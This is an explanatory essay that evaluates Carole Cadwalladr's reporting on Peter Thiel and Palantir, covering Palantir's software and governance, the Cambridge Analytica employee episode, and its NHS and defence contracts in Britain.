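# Carole Cadwalladr on Peter Thiel and Palantir

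## Who Cadwalladr and Thiel are, and what Palantir does

Carole Cadwalladr is a British investigative journalist, best known for her 2018 stories about Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Since 2017 she has also written about the investor Peter Thiel and Palantir, the US company he co-founded, which sells governments, armies and businesses software for combining and analysing large data sets. Her work on them focuses on a Palantir employee's dealings with Cambridge Analytica and on Palantir's contracts with the National Health Service and other parts of the British state. She also argues that Thiel's politics and Palantir's software together serve authoritarian government.

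Some of Cadwalladr's work on Thiel and Palantir is reporting from documents and sources, and some is clearly opinion. She wrote much of it with colleagues. To judge it, readers need a few facts about the two people and more about the software, because several of the disputes are about what it means for a company to have "access" to data.

### Cadwalladr's career

Cadwalladr grew up in Wales, studied at Oxford and trained at the *Daily Telegraph*. In 2005 she began writing features for the *Observer*, then the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Investigator* (2019), she came to investigations late and more or less by accident. At the end of 2016 she typed the beginning of a question about Jews into Google, accepted the suggested ending ("evil?") and found a neo-Nazi site third in the results. Her article about this led to a series on the large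 technology platforms, and by February 2017 the series had extended to Robert Mercer, the American hedge-fund billionaire who had put money into Cambridge Analytica.

A former employee of the firm told her to look for Christopher Wylie, a data consultant who had worked there. She spent about a year persuading him to speak publicly, sometimes talking with him on the phone for two hours a day. The *Observer* published his account in March 2018 together with the *New York Times* and the broadcaster Channel 4. She shared the *New York Times* byline with two of its reporters.

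Cadwalladr told Columbia Journalism Review that her basic skill was chatting to people, and two of her main articles touching on Palantir rely on unnamed sources. An editor at a conservative London paper told the magazine that she had become an activist who put politics ahead of accuracy. The magazine itself was less critical, saying that she had made some corrections, including one to a story on Brexit funding, but that small corrections are common in investigative work. Arron Banks, the insurance executive behind the Leave.EU campaign, sued her for libel over a remark about his relationship with the Russian government, in a case unrelated to Thiel or Palantir.

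In 2024 she widened her subject from particular firms to what she calls the "broligarchy", Silicon Valley billionaires whose companies have allied themselves with state power. The word dates from June 2024, according to her literary agency's page for her short book *How to Survive the Broligarchy*. She first used the book's title for a *Guardian* column after Donald Trump's election victory that November, and she also gave it to her newsletter. In a newsletter post called *The Nerve*, she described the big technology companies as players in a "global axis of autocracy".

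By then the *Guardian*'s owner had transferred Cadwalladr's old paper, the *Observer*, to Tortoise Media. In September 2025, she and four other senior *Observer* journalists started a publication called the Nerve. They paid for it partly with their redundancy money, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Former Observer big-hitters launch new title with redundancy payouts*. The founders stated their position openly in *A new independent media title covering culture, politics and tech*, their introduction to the Nerve, where they wrote that "big tech and the far right have merged". They had reached that conclusion before the Nerve published anything on Palantir, though this does not make the reporting wrong.

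### Thiel and his share of Palantir

Thiel co-founded the online payments company PayPal in 1998 and was its chief executive when eBay bought it in 2002. Two years later he lent Mark Zuckerberg $500,000. The loan became a 10.2 per cent stake in Facebook and a seat on its board, and made him the company's first outside investor, according to a biographical essay in The New York Review of Books. Palantir, which he founded in 2003 with his law-school friend Alex Karp and others, grew out of his idea that the software PayPal used to catch fraudsters might help the US government catch terrorists. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, was an early backer.

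Thiel was an early supporter of Donald Trump. He spoke at the Republican convention in 2016, gave $1.25 million to the campaign and worked on the presidential transition. JD Vance, now vice-president, once worked at Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel later helped fund his candidacy. Cadwalladr thinks Thiel's link to Palantir matters in large part because of these connections and his published doubts about democracy.

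Cadwalladr's 2017 article for the *Observer*, *The Great British Brexit Robbery*, described Palantir as "owned by Peter Thiel" and called him a co-founder of eBay. He did not co-found eBay, and he does not own Palantir in any ordinary sense. An article she co-wrote in March 2026 repeated the phrase "owned by Peter Thiel".

Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed US company sends its shareholders before their annual vote, gives Thiel's role and shareholding. He has chaired the board since 2003. On 6 April 2026 he held 98 million of roughly 2.4 billion ordinary shares, or about 4 per cent; the asset manager BlackRock, on its most recent declaration, held more. Some of Thiel's shares carry ten votes each, so he had 7.9 per cent of the votes. Karp, the chief executive, had 11.4 per cent of the votes.

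Those percentages exclude the most important part of the arrangement, a special class of share that Thiel, Karp and a third founder, Stephen Cohen, hold through a trust. The number of votes attached to these shares rises or falls so that the three men's combined vote can reach 49.999999 per cent, provided that they keep a minimum holding between them, normally 100 million shares and similar securities. If two of the three give the trustee the same instruction, the trustee casts the special shares that way, and about two-thirds of the founders' ordinary shares are voted the same way. The remaining third consists of about 58 million shares, more than half of Thiel's own, which he has kept back to vote as he likes. Most of them carry one vote each, so they come to only 1.9 per cent of the total vote.

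So Thiel cannot carry a vote alone, and Karp and Cohen could outvote him. If either of them sided with him, the two would lose only if nearly every other share was voted against them. He can sell up to 2 million shares by March 2027 under a trading plan reported in Fortune's *High flyer Palantir CEO Alex Karp spent 17 million on private jets* (2026), but that is only about a fiftieth of his holding and would not change this. "Chairman, and one of three founders who jointly control just under half the votes" is an accurate but clumsy description of Thiel. "Peter Thiel's surveillance firm", which the Nerve used in a headline in April 2026 and in the summary beneath another in January 2026, is less precise. Others also describe the company as Thiel's. The New York Review of Books observed that people stopped saying "Alex Karp's Palantir" and started saying "Peter Thiel's Palantir" once Thiel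 had come out for Trump.

### What the software does

Palantir began by building software for American counter-terrorism investigators and later began selling to businesses too. By the end of 2025 it had more than 4,400 employees, and it made a profit of about $1.6 billion that year. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists four main products. Gotham is for defence and intelligence work, though other parts of government also use it. Foundry is the general-purpose data platform, and the NHS system runs on it. Apollo installs and updates the other products wherever a customer keeps its computers, and AIP adds artificial intelligence.

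Palantir's basic job is data integration, which means linking records from separate databases so that people can search and analyse them together. A large organisation usually keeps its records in dozens of systems that it bought at different times and that do not work together. Engineers connect each system to the platform and convert its data to a common format.

The platform then matches records. One database may list a woman under her married name with a date of birth, and another under her maiden name with a telephone number. If enough details agree, the platform can treat the two records as one person. This is more ordinary than Palantir's reputation suggests. Vincent (2025), in *All your data belongs to us*, a *New Statesman* review of a biography of Karp, called the product "Google for chaotic organisations". He summarised one CIA analyst's testimony as saying that a search for a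 name now also brought up the misspelt versions, which was pretty useful.

Palantir calls the resulting model an "Ontology". It turns each row in a table into an object, such as a patient, a bed or a lorry, with links to other objects. A user can look up a person and follow the links to addresses, vehicles or other people, often on a map or a diagram. The model also holds the organisation's rules and actions, so a member of staff might reassign a bed from the screen that showed it was free. The analysis built on this model includes forecasts, statistical models and, since 2023, large language models from other companies, which AIP connects to the customer's data. Access controls determine who can open what, and Palantir says these restrictions stay with the data from the original source through to any analysis that people share.

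Joining two files can reveal a risk that neither reveals alone. Suppose an electricity company has a file listing 14 Mill Lane, a contact telephone number and a power cut planned for Thursday, but no name. A hospital has a file listing Jon Harte, who uses a ventilator at home, with the same telephone number and an address he left in the spring. The electricity company does not know that anyone at Mill Lane needs a ventilator, and the hospital does not know that Harte lives there or that the power is going off. Someone who joins the files on the telephone number can see that Harte is due to lose power and take him a battery on Wednesday.

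If a list of people whose visas have expired replaced the hospital's file, the same join would produce an address for immigration officers. And if the telephone number really belonged to Harte's sister, who lives at Mill Lane without him, the error that would have wasted a nurse's journey would instead send officers to the wrong home.

Palantir's real customers cover about that range. The Week's *Why Palantir is fast becoming one of the world's most notorious companies* lists Covid testing and tracing alongside investigations by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. It also describes Project Maven, a US military system that combines drone, satellite and other data to flag possible targets for human analysts.

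People often say that Palantir does not itself gather data, as The New York Review of Books put it. That is a fair account of who collects the data, but it does not limit what a customer may put into the software. According to Vincent, the platform that ICE ordered in 2025 for $30 million was to take in social media and telephone location records as well as government files.

The other is Palantir's claim that it supplies tools and leaves policy to its customers. Vincent calls this disingenuous, arguing that a government without the expertise to judge what its data can support will let the tools shape its policy. The Mill Lane example suggests that each side is partly right. The customer chooses which files to use and what to do with the answer. But somebody also has to decide how much agreement counts as a match, and a customer that cannot check that decision has in practice left it to the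 supplier.

### Controllers, processors and "access"

British data protection law divides responsibility for personal data between two roles. The data controller decides why and how an organisation uses the data. The data processor is a firm that handles the data on the controller's instructions and may not use it for its own purposes. If it does, the law treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's liabilities. If the hospital had hired a software company to run the join, the hospital would have been the controller and the company a processor, even if the company's engineers could open the file with Harte's name in it.

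This is why people arguing about Palantir's "access" can be talking about different things. A minister who says the state still owns and controls the data is talking about rights, while a critic who replies that Palantir's staff could look at it anyway is talking about capability. Both can be correct about the same system, because a processor's duties limit what it may legally do, but whether its staff are physically able to do more depends on factors such as who grants the permissions, who reads the logs and whose computers hold the data.

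Another problem is that combining data can reveal secrets that no single piece contains. *'It beggars belief'* (Young and Cadwalladr, 2026) reports this concern from two unnamed systems engineers working with the Ministry of Defence. One gave a hypothetical example in which a parcel label carries a NATO part number, a delivery address on Diego Garcia and an arrival date. None of these details is classified, but together they show where and when a nuclear submarine will be, which is secret. Palantir's spokesman called the engineers' claims "entirely false". The example shows that such a disclosure is possible, but it is not evidence that anyone at Palantir has combined data in this way.

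The law on controllers and processors would not settle that case, because it covers personal data and data about a submarine is not personal. The contract matters there, particularly its terms on who owns the analysis. The same question came up when the New York Police Department cancelled its Palantir contract in 2017. Young and Cadwalladr, drawing on BuzzFeed's reporting at the time, write that nobody disputed that the police owned the data they had put in, but that Palantir claimed the resulting analysis as its intellectual property.

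### Her writing on Thiel and Palantir, by date

Cadwalladr wrote only some of The Nerve's articles on Palantir. The outlet's index page, *Palantir*, also lists articles by Max Colbert, Rei Takver and others that do not carry her byline.

- May 2017: an investigation for the *Observer*, *The Great British Brexit Robbery*. It is mainly about Cambridge Analytica and the Brexit referendum, and includes a few paragraphs on that firm's contacts with Palantir.
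- March 2018: the Cambridge Analytica investigation, published jointly with the *New York Times* and Channel 4. Its subject was Facebook data, though Palantir admitted in the same month that one of its employees had dealt with the firm.
- April 2020: comments on Palantir, early in the pandemic.
- 2025: newsletter writing and, in June, an interview. In November came a column for the Nerve on whether artificial intelligence was a financial bubble, in which Thiel appears as a seller of shares.
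- 27 January 2026: an investigation of Palantir's contracts with the British state, which Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert (2026) published as *Revealed*.
- 30 January 2026: a column under her name alone, arguing that the United States was sliding into "technofascism", her term for fascism joined with advanced surveillance technology, and that Britain could follow.
- March and April 2026: three co-written investigations. Charlie Young worked with her on the Ministry of Defence engineers, Ian Tucker on British pension money invested in Palantir, and both of them on the officials Palantir had hired.
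- Later in 2026: an introduction to an investigation of Palantir's business across Europe. The reporting was by a consortium led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money, and Sebastiaan Brommersma wrote it up. Her author page, *Carole Cadwalladr*, also lists a news story about a letter to Clive Lewis, a Labour MP critical of Palantir, from Tom Watson, a peer who had just joined the company.

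## The Palantir employee who dealt with Cambridge Analytica

Palantir's contact with Cambridge Analytica began before that company was founded, when there was only SCL, a British contractor that ran election campaigns, mainly in developing countries, and did propaganda work for armed forces. In June 2013 Sophie Schmidt, a former SCL intern and the daughter of Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, met SCL's chief executive, Alexander Nix, in London. She reportedly told him that he needed to get into data and should meet Palantir.

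Cadwalladr's source for this story in *The Great British Brexit Robbery* was a former employee she called Paul. Christopher Wylie, who joined SCL as research director that same June, repeated it to MPs in March 2018, in evidence published as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). He had probably heard it from colleagues, because he said Schmidt had worked for Nix before he arrived. But he himself remembered that one of the first emails he received at the firm was a question about Palantir, and that people there kept asking whether they could do something with it.

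### What Cadwalladr reported in 2017

In her article of 7 May 2017, Cadwalladr reported that witnesses and emails confirmed the two firms had met in 2013. She also reported that documents showed "at least one senior Palantir employee" had advised on a project in Trinidad and on later political work in the United States, and that Palantir had decided against a formal arrangement because of the risk to its reputation.

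SCL was working in Trinidad for several government ministers. According to documents the *Observer* had seen, it proposed to capture citizens' browsing history in bulk, record phone calls and build a national police database that scored each person on how likely they were to commit a crime. Combining records on a whole population was close to what Palantir already sold to governments, which may be why SCL wanted advice from someone who worked there.

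All this was careful, and later disclosures supported most of it. Cadwalladr then went further, asking whether the Palantir connection was merely a telling detail or "a clue to something else going on". She wrote that "ideologically aligned billionaires", Robert Mercer and Peter Thiel, owned the two companies. She had evidence that an employee had given advice, but none that either investor had arranged it or knew about it. She has since made the episode part of her wider argument about technology billionaires and state power.

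The article says that Cadwalladr found Wylie and that he refused to comment, but Wylie told MPs that he started working with her very shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and was one of her key anonymous sources that spring. Both accounts can be true if he refused only to speak under his own name. In that case, his evidence in 2018 was not independent confirmation of what she had already published. The documents are better evidence because other newspapers could check them.

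### Wylie's evidence and Palantir's two statements

Wylie appeared before the committee on 27 March 2018, ten days after his story became public. The hearing lasted almost four hours, and Palantir came up in one answer and a later aside. In the answer, he said that senior Palantir employees had worked on the Facebook data, that Palantir staff had come into the office and "helped build the models", and that he and his colleagues had also visited Palantir. He also said that the two companies had never signed a contract. In the aside, he said that Palantir staff had had access to the data, as had "all kinds of people".

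Some coverage did not distinguish between the company and its staff. In the Bloomberg report *Peter Thiel's Palantir Says Rogue Employee Engaged With Cambridge Analytica*, Chapman summarised Wylie as saying that Palantir had helped by building algorithms from the Facebook data.

Palantir first told the technology site TechCrunch that it had "never had a relationship with Cambridge Analytica" and had never worked on any of its data, a statement quoted in The Stanford Daily's *What is 'Stanford Analytica' anyway?*. But the *New York Times* had obtained documents and emails showing that Alfredas Chmieliauskas, a Palantir employee in London, had worked closely with Cambridge Analytica's data scientists. Within hours Palantir changed its position, according to Fox Business' *Peter Thiel company employee draws Cambridge Analytica probe*, and said "We learned today that an employee" had dealt with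 people associated with Cambridge Analytica in 2013 and 2014 "in an entirely personal capacity".

The *New York Times* therefore deserves credit for the name and the central documents, but Cadwalladr had reported the essential fact more than ten months earlier, without naming anyone.

Her earlier report also makes "we learned today" hard to accept without some explanation. The *Observer* asked Palantir in 2017 whether it had any relationship with Cambridge Analytica, then printed the claim about a senior employee. Either nobody at Palantir looked into it, or somebody did and missed him. The two newspapers also differ on how the company first responded. Cadwalladr's 2017 article says that Palantir declined to comment, while the *Guardian*'s report of the admission, on 28 March 2018, says that it had issued a denial. If Palantir did issue a denial, it was wrong.

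### How the quiz collected the data

Wylie's most serious claim was about the Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica got the data through Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, and his company Global Science Research (GSR). People took a personality survey and connected an app to their Facebook accounts. SCL paid for the survey through Qualtrics and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, services that recruit people to answer questions online. Kogan's contract paid him £3.14, a joke about pi, but let him keep the data for research.

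The app collected each user's profile and those of their friends, which Facebook allowed developers to do until 2015. The friends had not installed the app, and most did not know it existed. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a data-rights campaigner who gave evidence to MPs beside Wylie, explained that users were treated as having let their friends consent for them when they accepted Facebook's settings. He called this a "legal fiction". Facebook made the narrower complaint that Kogan had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica.

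Before collecting data on a large scale, Wylie's team needed to know whether it could match Facebook profiles to the right names and addresses on an electoral register, even for people with common names like John Smith. Palantir does this kind of data integration. A trial with 10,000 app users in late May 2014 went well, the firm signed a much larger contract in the first week of June, and collection continued until September.

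Cadwalladr and Graham-Harrison (2018), in *50 million Facebook profiles harvested for Cambridge Analytica in major data breach*, gave the figure that the documents supported. Wylie thought the true number was much higher, and in April 2018 Facebook put it at up to 87 million. About 270,000 people had installed the app, by Facebook's count. The multiplication works like this:

| Profiles collected | People who installed the app | Average per installer |
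|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 270,000 | about 185 |
| 87 million | 270,000 | about 322 |

These averages count each person once. Many people would have been friends with more than one installer, so the installers' friend lists must have been longer on average than the table shows.

The method was also cheap. Wylie put the project's cost at roughly $1 million, or nearly four dollars for each installer but only two cents for each of 50 million profiles. Nix had told the same committee in February 2018 that none of the firm's data came from GSR. Three weeks later, in a press release denying the newspapers' allegations, Cambridge Analytica (2018) acknowledged receiving Facebook data from GSR. It said it had hired GSR in good faith to supply data legally.

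### The email of May 2014

The most damaging document for Chmieliauskas was an email he sent in May 2014. The *New York Times* reported that he suggested replicating the work of "the cambridge prof" as a mobile app that connected to Facebook, and thought this might give the firm leverage in negotiating with the professor.

The professor was probably Michal Kosinski, then deputy director of Cambridge's psychometrics centre. Wylie told MPs that SCL had been working with Kosinski and his colleague David Stillwell until Kosinski asked for $500,000 and half the royalties. Kogan then offered to do the job if the firm covered his costs, leaving any commercial deal until later. If Kosinski was the professor, the email seems to suggest that he might lower his price if the firm showed it could make what he was selling itself.

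It is good evidence that Chmieliauskas knew what data the firm wanted and was helping to get it, which is considerably more than social contact. It is much weaker evidence that he invented the method, because psychologists at Cambridge had already used Facebook profiles to predict personality, and he explicitly proposed copying existing work. The Tom's Hardware title *A Palantir Employee Taught Cambridge Analytica How To Harvest Facebook Data* therefore claims too much.

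The email also does not show that anyone acted on Chmieliauskas's suggestion. Kogan's trial with 10,000 users took place in the same month, and Wylie said a smaller pilot came before it, so the project may already have been under way when Chmieliauskas wrote. Wylie said the firm chose Kogan because of shared contacts at the university and Kosinski's price, and did not mention advice from Palantir. On this evidence, the harvesting would probably have gone ahead without Chmieliauskas, although he may have encouraged it.

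Even if Chmieliauskas had no part in collecting the profiles, he may have helped with the models used to analyse them. Wylie said that Palantir staff did so, and the *New York Times* reported that Chmieliauskas worked closely with the data scientists, which is consistent with Wylie's claim for one employee. How much he contributed remains unclear.

### One employee, and in what capacity?

Palantir told Bloomberg that its investigation was continuing but had so far identified only one employee. Wylie spoke of several but gave no names or number. He had given the committee documents and said he had more to provide, but the published emails identify only Chmieliauskas. Cadwalladr's "at least one" was well chosen, because one employee's involvement is established and that of any others depends on Wylie's word.

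Cadwalladr and Wylie both used the word "senior". According to his LinkedIn profile, Chmieliauskas had worked in business development at Palantir since 2013, so he had been there less than a year and a half when he proposed the app. That does not rule out a senior post, but nothing in the profile suggests that he could commit the company to anything.

It is harder to decide whether he was acting privately. There was no contract, and Chapman, citing emails that Palantir supplied, reported that the employee used a personal Gmail account. Palantir also said that Cambridge Analytica had approached it several times and that it had refused each time because it did not work on elections anywhere. These facts support the company, though it chose which emails to release.

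But other emails that the *New York Times* saw indicate that Nix and Chmieliauskas tried to revive talks about a formal partnership in early 2014, and that Palantir's executives again declined. People in business development normally look for new customers, and an employee who tries to bring in a client is doing company business even if his superiors turn the client down. After they refused, he seems to have carried on helping by himself, so "personal capacity" is a reasonable description of that later period, but "entirely personal" does not describe all of 2013 and 2014.

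Wylie's account of staff visiting each other's offices would also count against Palantir, because meetings in its own offices would be hard to hide from the company. But without dates or names, nobody can tell whether the visits were for the official talks, which Palantir could have held before saying no, or for work on the Facebook data.

### Did Cambridge Analytica's methods work?

How much this affected voters depends on whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked as advertised. The firm aimed to predict people's personalities from their data and send them messages to match. Wylie gave MPs the example of people who were both very open to new ideas and very anxious, who he said were more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

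In her 2017 article, Cadwalladr raised the objection that the firm had oversold itself. She answered it by quoting another former employee, who said that Mercer had insisted on controlled trials before investing and was too clever to "splash $15m on bullshit". That answer relies on Mercer's judgement, and the article gives no results from the trials. Wylie said that advertisements by AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that built software for SCL, persuaded 5 to 7 per cent of people to take a further step, such as donating or giving an email address, compared with the usual 1 or 2 per cent. Those figures do not show whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

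People inside the business were less impressed. Emma Briant, an academic who studied SCL for a decade, submitted interviews with several of them to Parliament. In *Three Explanatory Essays Giving Context and Analysis to Submitted Evidence*, she recounts that SCL's founder, Nigel Oakes, thought the new data techniques were powerful but still in their infancy. He said that you could "forget all the micro-targeting" in explaining Trump's victory, and credited Trump's willingness to say what people wanted to hear. Brittany Kaiser, a director of Cambridge Analytica, told Briant that the psychological data had gone into the firm's models, though less than some people supposed. Briant recorded both interviews before Wylie went public, when the firm still had a product to sell and its staff had less reason to play down their methods. Briant thought the campaigns were manipulative and harmful.

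Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had opened an investigation after one of Cadwalladr's earlier articles. In October 2020 she wrote to the parliamentary committee with her conclusions. She found that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some of its own staff had doubted how accurate its predictions were. She also found that the company had not been involved in the Brexit referendum "beyond some initial enquiries", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Cambridge Analytica*.

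That seriously weakened the larger claim of an article subtitled "how our democracy was hijacked". Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign, had said in 2017 that Cambridge Analytica played "~0%" of a role, and Denham's finding supports him on that point. It also fits Wylie's evidence that the Facebook data was mostly about Americans. Nix had earlier told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that a public appearance with Leave.EU, the rival Brexit campaign, concerned work the firm only hoped to do. But much of Cadwalladr's case about the referendum concerned AggregateIQ, which received a large share of Vote Leave's budget, and her questions about coordinated spending did not depend on whether personality targeting worked.

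### What emerged later about Palantir

Denham's conclusions were about Cambridge Analytica's own data and campaigns, and did not establish how many Palantir employees had helped it. Questioning in the US Congress in April 2018 did not establish this either. Mark Zuckerberg said he was "not that familiar with what Palantir does", although Palantir's chairman, Thiel, sat on Facebook's board.

BuzzFeed News' *Palantir had no policy on social media data collection* describes internal Palantir memos. In October 2014 a senior engineer wrote that the company's case-by-case approach to social media data was "becoming unworkable". Palantir's European privacy advisers had said they were generally comfortable with monitoring public posts, but worried about storing people's data for long periods or reselling it without consent. In January 2015 staff were still surveying how Palantir's customers used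 such data.

The memos do not mention Cambridge Analytica, and BuzzFeed News found no sign that the case prompted the new policy. A rule about customers' data might not have stopped an employee from advising another firm through his own email account. But Palantir had no comprehensive policy on social media data when Chmieliauskas proposed his app. The company would not tell the reporter what social media data it had itself obtained before Facebook tightened its rules in 2015, or whether it had combined any of it with other databases.

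## Palantir's contracts with the NHS and the British state

In April 2020 a *Guardian* colleague of Cadwalladr's reported on Palantir's work with NHS Covid data, and Cadwalladr commented on the story. She published her own investigations of the company's British contracts in 2026, all of them co-written.

Palantir's first NHS job was an emergency contract for its Foundry platform, which it got without competition for £1, according to *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026). In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium led by Palantir to supply the Federated Data Platform (FDP), in a contract worth up to £330m over seven years. (Computer Weekly gives higher figures, £360m over five years and £480m with extensions.) NHS England held a competition for this contract and says the process took more than 15 months from business case to award, but Palantir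 had already run NHS data on Foundry when it entered.

The FDP connects data from hospitals' existing systems, so that someone scheduling an operation can see in one place what the patient needs and which theatre is free (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). Each NHS trust, which runs one or more hospitals, and each integrated care board, which plans and pays for an area's services, has its own version and is the data controller for it. NHS England runs a national version for planning, and local organisations remove names and NHS numbers from the data they share with it.

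### How much the state has spent

On 27 January 2026 Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert reported in The Nerve that Palantir had won at least 34 British state contracts worth at least £670m, including one for £15m with the nuclear weapons agency. The customers ranged from local councils to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

In October Max Colbert, writing alone, raised the total to just over £992m since 2014. He used new freedom of information disclosures, departmental spending records and contracts reported since January. Some of the increase is therefore older spending that the first count had missed. About £372m of the total had not yet been paid, and his figures imply this breakdown:

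| | Paid | Not yet paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Data Platform | £198m | £132m | £330m |
| Ministry of Defence deal of December 2025 | none | £241m | £241m |
| Everything else since 2014 | £421m | none | £421m |
| All contracts (rounded) | £620m | £372m | £992m |

Colbert's phrase "spent or agreed to spend" is accurate, but his headline that the contracts "hit £1bn" could easily mislead someone who reads no further. At £99m a year, the rate in the table for the first two years, the £330m for the NHS contract would run out in the summer of 2027. Either the early years were unusually expensive or the platform will cost more than the commonly quoted figure.

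Cadwalladr wrote about the defence deal in a newsletter post, *Peter Thiel's New Model Army*. The ministry awarded it without competition, and the Labour MP Rachael Maskell told the Commons that it had tripled the size of an existing contract. Cadwalladr saw the same pattern in the £1 NHS contract. A cheap or small first contract makes a larger one easier to win, although in the NHS's case other companies had the chance to bid.

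Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, has asked why Palantir is not on the Cabinet Office's list of strategic suppliers, each of which has an official overseeing its dealings with government. People in the industry assume the threshold for inclusion is £100m a year. The NHS platform alone comes just short of that, and the Ministry of Defence's spending on Palantir, which averaged about £39m a year from 2021 to 2026, would take the company past it. The Cabinet Office told Wrigley in March that it had no plans to add Palantir to the list.

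Cadwalladr and Tucker reported on 19 March that British institutions, including some of the largest pension providers, had more than £5bn invested in Palantir. Tucker later reported alone that the universities' pension fund held £45m. These investments matter to savers who object to the company, but they aren't state support. A fund that buys shares from another investor pays that investor, not Palantir, and many funds automatically hold shares in every large company.

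### Would Palantir be a shadow of itself without Britain?

Cadwalladr has claimed that without its UK contracts Palantir would be a shadow of itself. The sums above make this very unlikely. Palantir has recently received about £138m a year (roughly $186m) from the NHS platform and the Ministry of Defence combined. That is equal to less than an eighth of its 2025 profit of about $1.6bn, and an even smaller share of its revenue.

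Some of the NHS money goes to Palantir's partners in the consortium, but the calculation leaves out private British customers and smaller public contracts. Even if the Ministry of Defence paid all £241m of its new deal in a single year, that year's payments from the NHS and the ministry would total less than a third of Palantir's profit last year.

Young, Cadwalladr and Tucker (2026), in *The Palantir pipeline*, call the British government Palantir's second biggest client. This may well be true, since Britain could rank second and still be far behind the American government, the biggest client. Britain may be worth more to Palantir than it pays, because a health service is a useful customer to show to other countries, though Cadwalladr's claim was about size rather than reputation.

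### Who can see patients' records

Cadwalladr's most alarming claim about the NHS is that Palantir has access to the whole nation's medical records. Her introduction to Colbert and Chowdhury's article, the only part of it she wrote, describes the FDP as "handling the entire nation's sensitive health data".

That is too broad, because the platform covers only England and not every English trust uses it. It mainly holds what hospitals need to run their services, such as referral lists, diagnostic data, bed numbers and theatre schedules. It is not a copy of everyone's GP record, and at a Health and Social Care Committee hearing in June 2026 an MP called primary care "a big data blank". Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer for NHS England and the health department, told the same hearing that the platform was mainly an operational system for hospitals and that the planned single patient record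 was a different project.

The official account of who could see the data was also wrong. NHS England said in its data protection impact assessment, which sets out a system's privacy risks and safeguards, that only NHS staff with a legitimate need could see identifiable patient information. On 3 June Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of health data, disclosed that some external contractors could also see it in the National Data Integration Tenant, a staging area for data on its way to the national version of the platform. Her office had reviewed the assessment but had not known about the contractors' access.

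Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) says the outlet reported in May that the contractors, including Palantir staff, had "unlimited" access. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, replied that the word described a technical permission inside one staging environment: "It is not unlimited access to NHS patient data." His correction about the extent of the access is fair, but he did not deny that Palantir's staff had access.

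Ministers usually cite the legal position. Baroness Merron, a health minister, told the Lords in March that Palantir acted on NHS England's instructions and "does not, as I said, own or control NHS data", according to Hansard's *NHS* (2026). But the patients who wrote to Byrne were worried about who could see the data.

Preet Kaur Gill, the minister for health innovation, apologised to MPs for the error and said that NHS England had misdescribed the access but had not changed it. She said that contractors need a legitimate purpose, get access for a limited time and have their activity logged. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director responsible for the platform, added that contractors must renew their permission every three months and that a separate team audits the logs. That team also works for NHS England, so patients are relying on oversight by the organisation that misdescribed the access.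 Neither Byrne nor the MPs alleged that a contractor had misused a record.

A defensible version of Cadwalladr's claim is that some Palantir staff can see identifiable information about patients in England, in one part of the system, under rules that NHS England both sets and checks. This narrower claim is still serious, even though it does not cover the whole nation.

Patients who object to this can do little about it. The national data opt-out covers research and planning, and Byrne explained that it does not currently apply to the FDP, which supports care. *WIN* (2026), by Good Law Project, which campaigned against the contract, says that more than 60,000 people had opted out of medical research over privacy concerns by September. Anyone who opted out because of Palantir withheld their data from researchers but not from the FDP.

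### What combined data could reveal

In their 13 March article on the Ministry of Defence, Young and Cadwalladr objected that a company can learn secrets from data it does not own, giving the example of a parcel for Diego Garcia. Palantir rejected the engineers' claims, and the article gives no instance of the company learning secrets this way.

The clearest thing Palantir can learn from its NHS work is how the health service operates. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the committee that the supplier would have extracted "a huge amount of insight" about hospitals' workflows and the questions their staff ask of the data. Wrigley, who has read the contract closely, said it was the first he had seen that mentioned know-how, which belongs entirely to Palantir. Palantir can learn all this without anyone breaking a rule or identifying a patient. But the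 public is paying to make its supplier better at the work than any rival, which is one way a customer becomes dependent.

### Dependence on an American supplier

Vendor lock-in means depending on a supplier because leaving would be slow, costly or risky. NHS England says it planned for this. It owns the intellectual property in the tools made for it and in the "canonical data model", a standard way of recording things such as dates, beds and procedures. It can take both to another company.

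Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault. Each hospital keeps its own safety deposit box but uses the vault's tools to build inside it. A hospital that moves to another bank leaves some of those tools behind. He agreed that the hospitals most at risk were those that had little before and were building from scratch. These hospitals also seem to benefit most, so the NHS becomes more dependent on the platform as the platform succeeds.

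Gill told MPs that "We are not locked into Palantir" and pointed out that the government had already stopped using it for the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme. Five months later a government review concluded that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. In her introduction, Cadwalladr says campaigners had warned about exactly this dependency.

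She is partly right. But the NHS would have struggled to replace any supplier of a national system in four months, because the original procurement took 15 and nobody had started a new one. Officials had known the date since they signed the contract, so the review shows poor planning at least as clearly as lock-in.

Cadwalladr adds that Palantir has close ties to a foreign government. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a similar view in June, saying that reliance on a few American providers could leave public services "at the mercy of foreign actors", as quoted in Dawn's *MPs urge London to end contract with AI firm* (2026). Gill replied that the data stays in Britain and belongs to the NHS. That helps with the fear that someone will take the records away, but much less with the fear that Washington might one day press Palantir to withdraw its engineers and updates.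 Hospitals would then have their data and a platform that nobody was maintaining. No such threat has been reported, and how far to guard against it is a political judgement.

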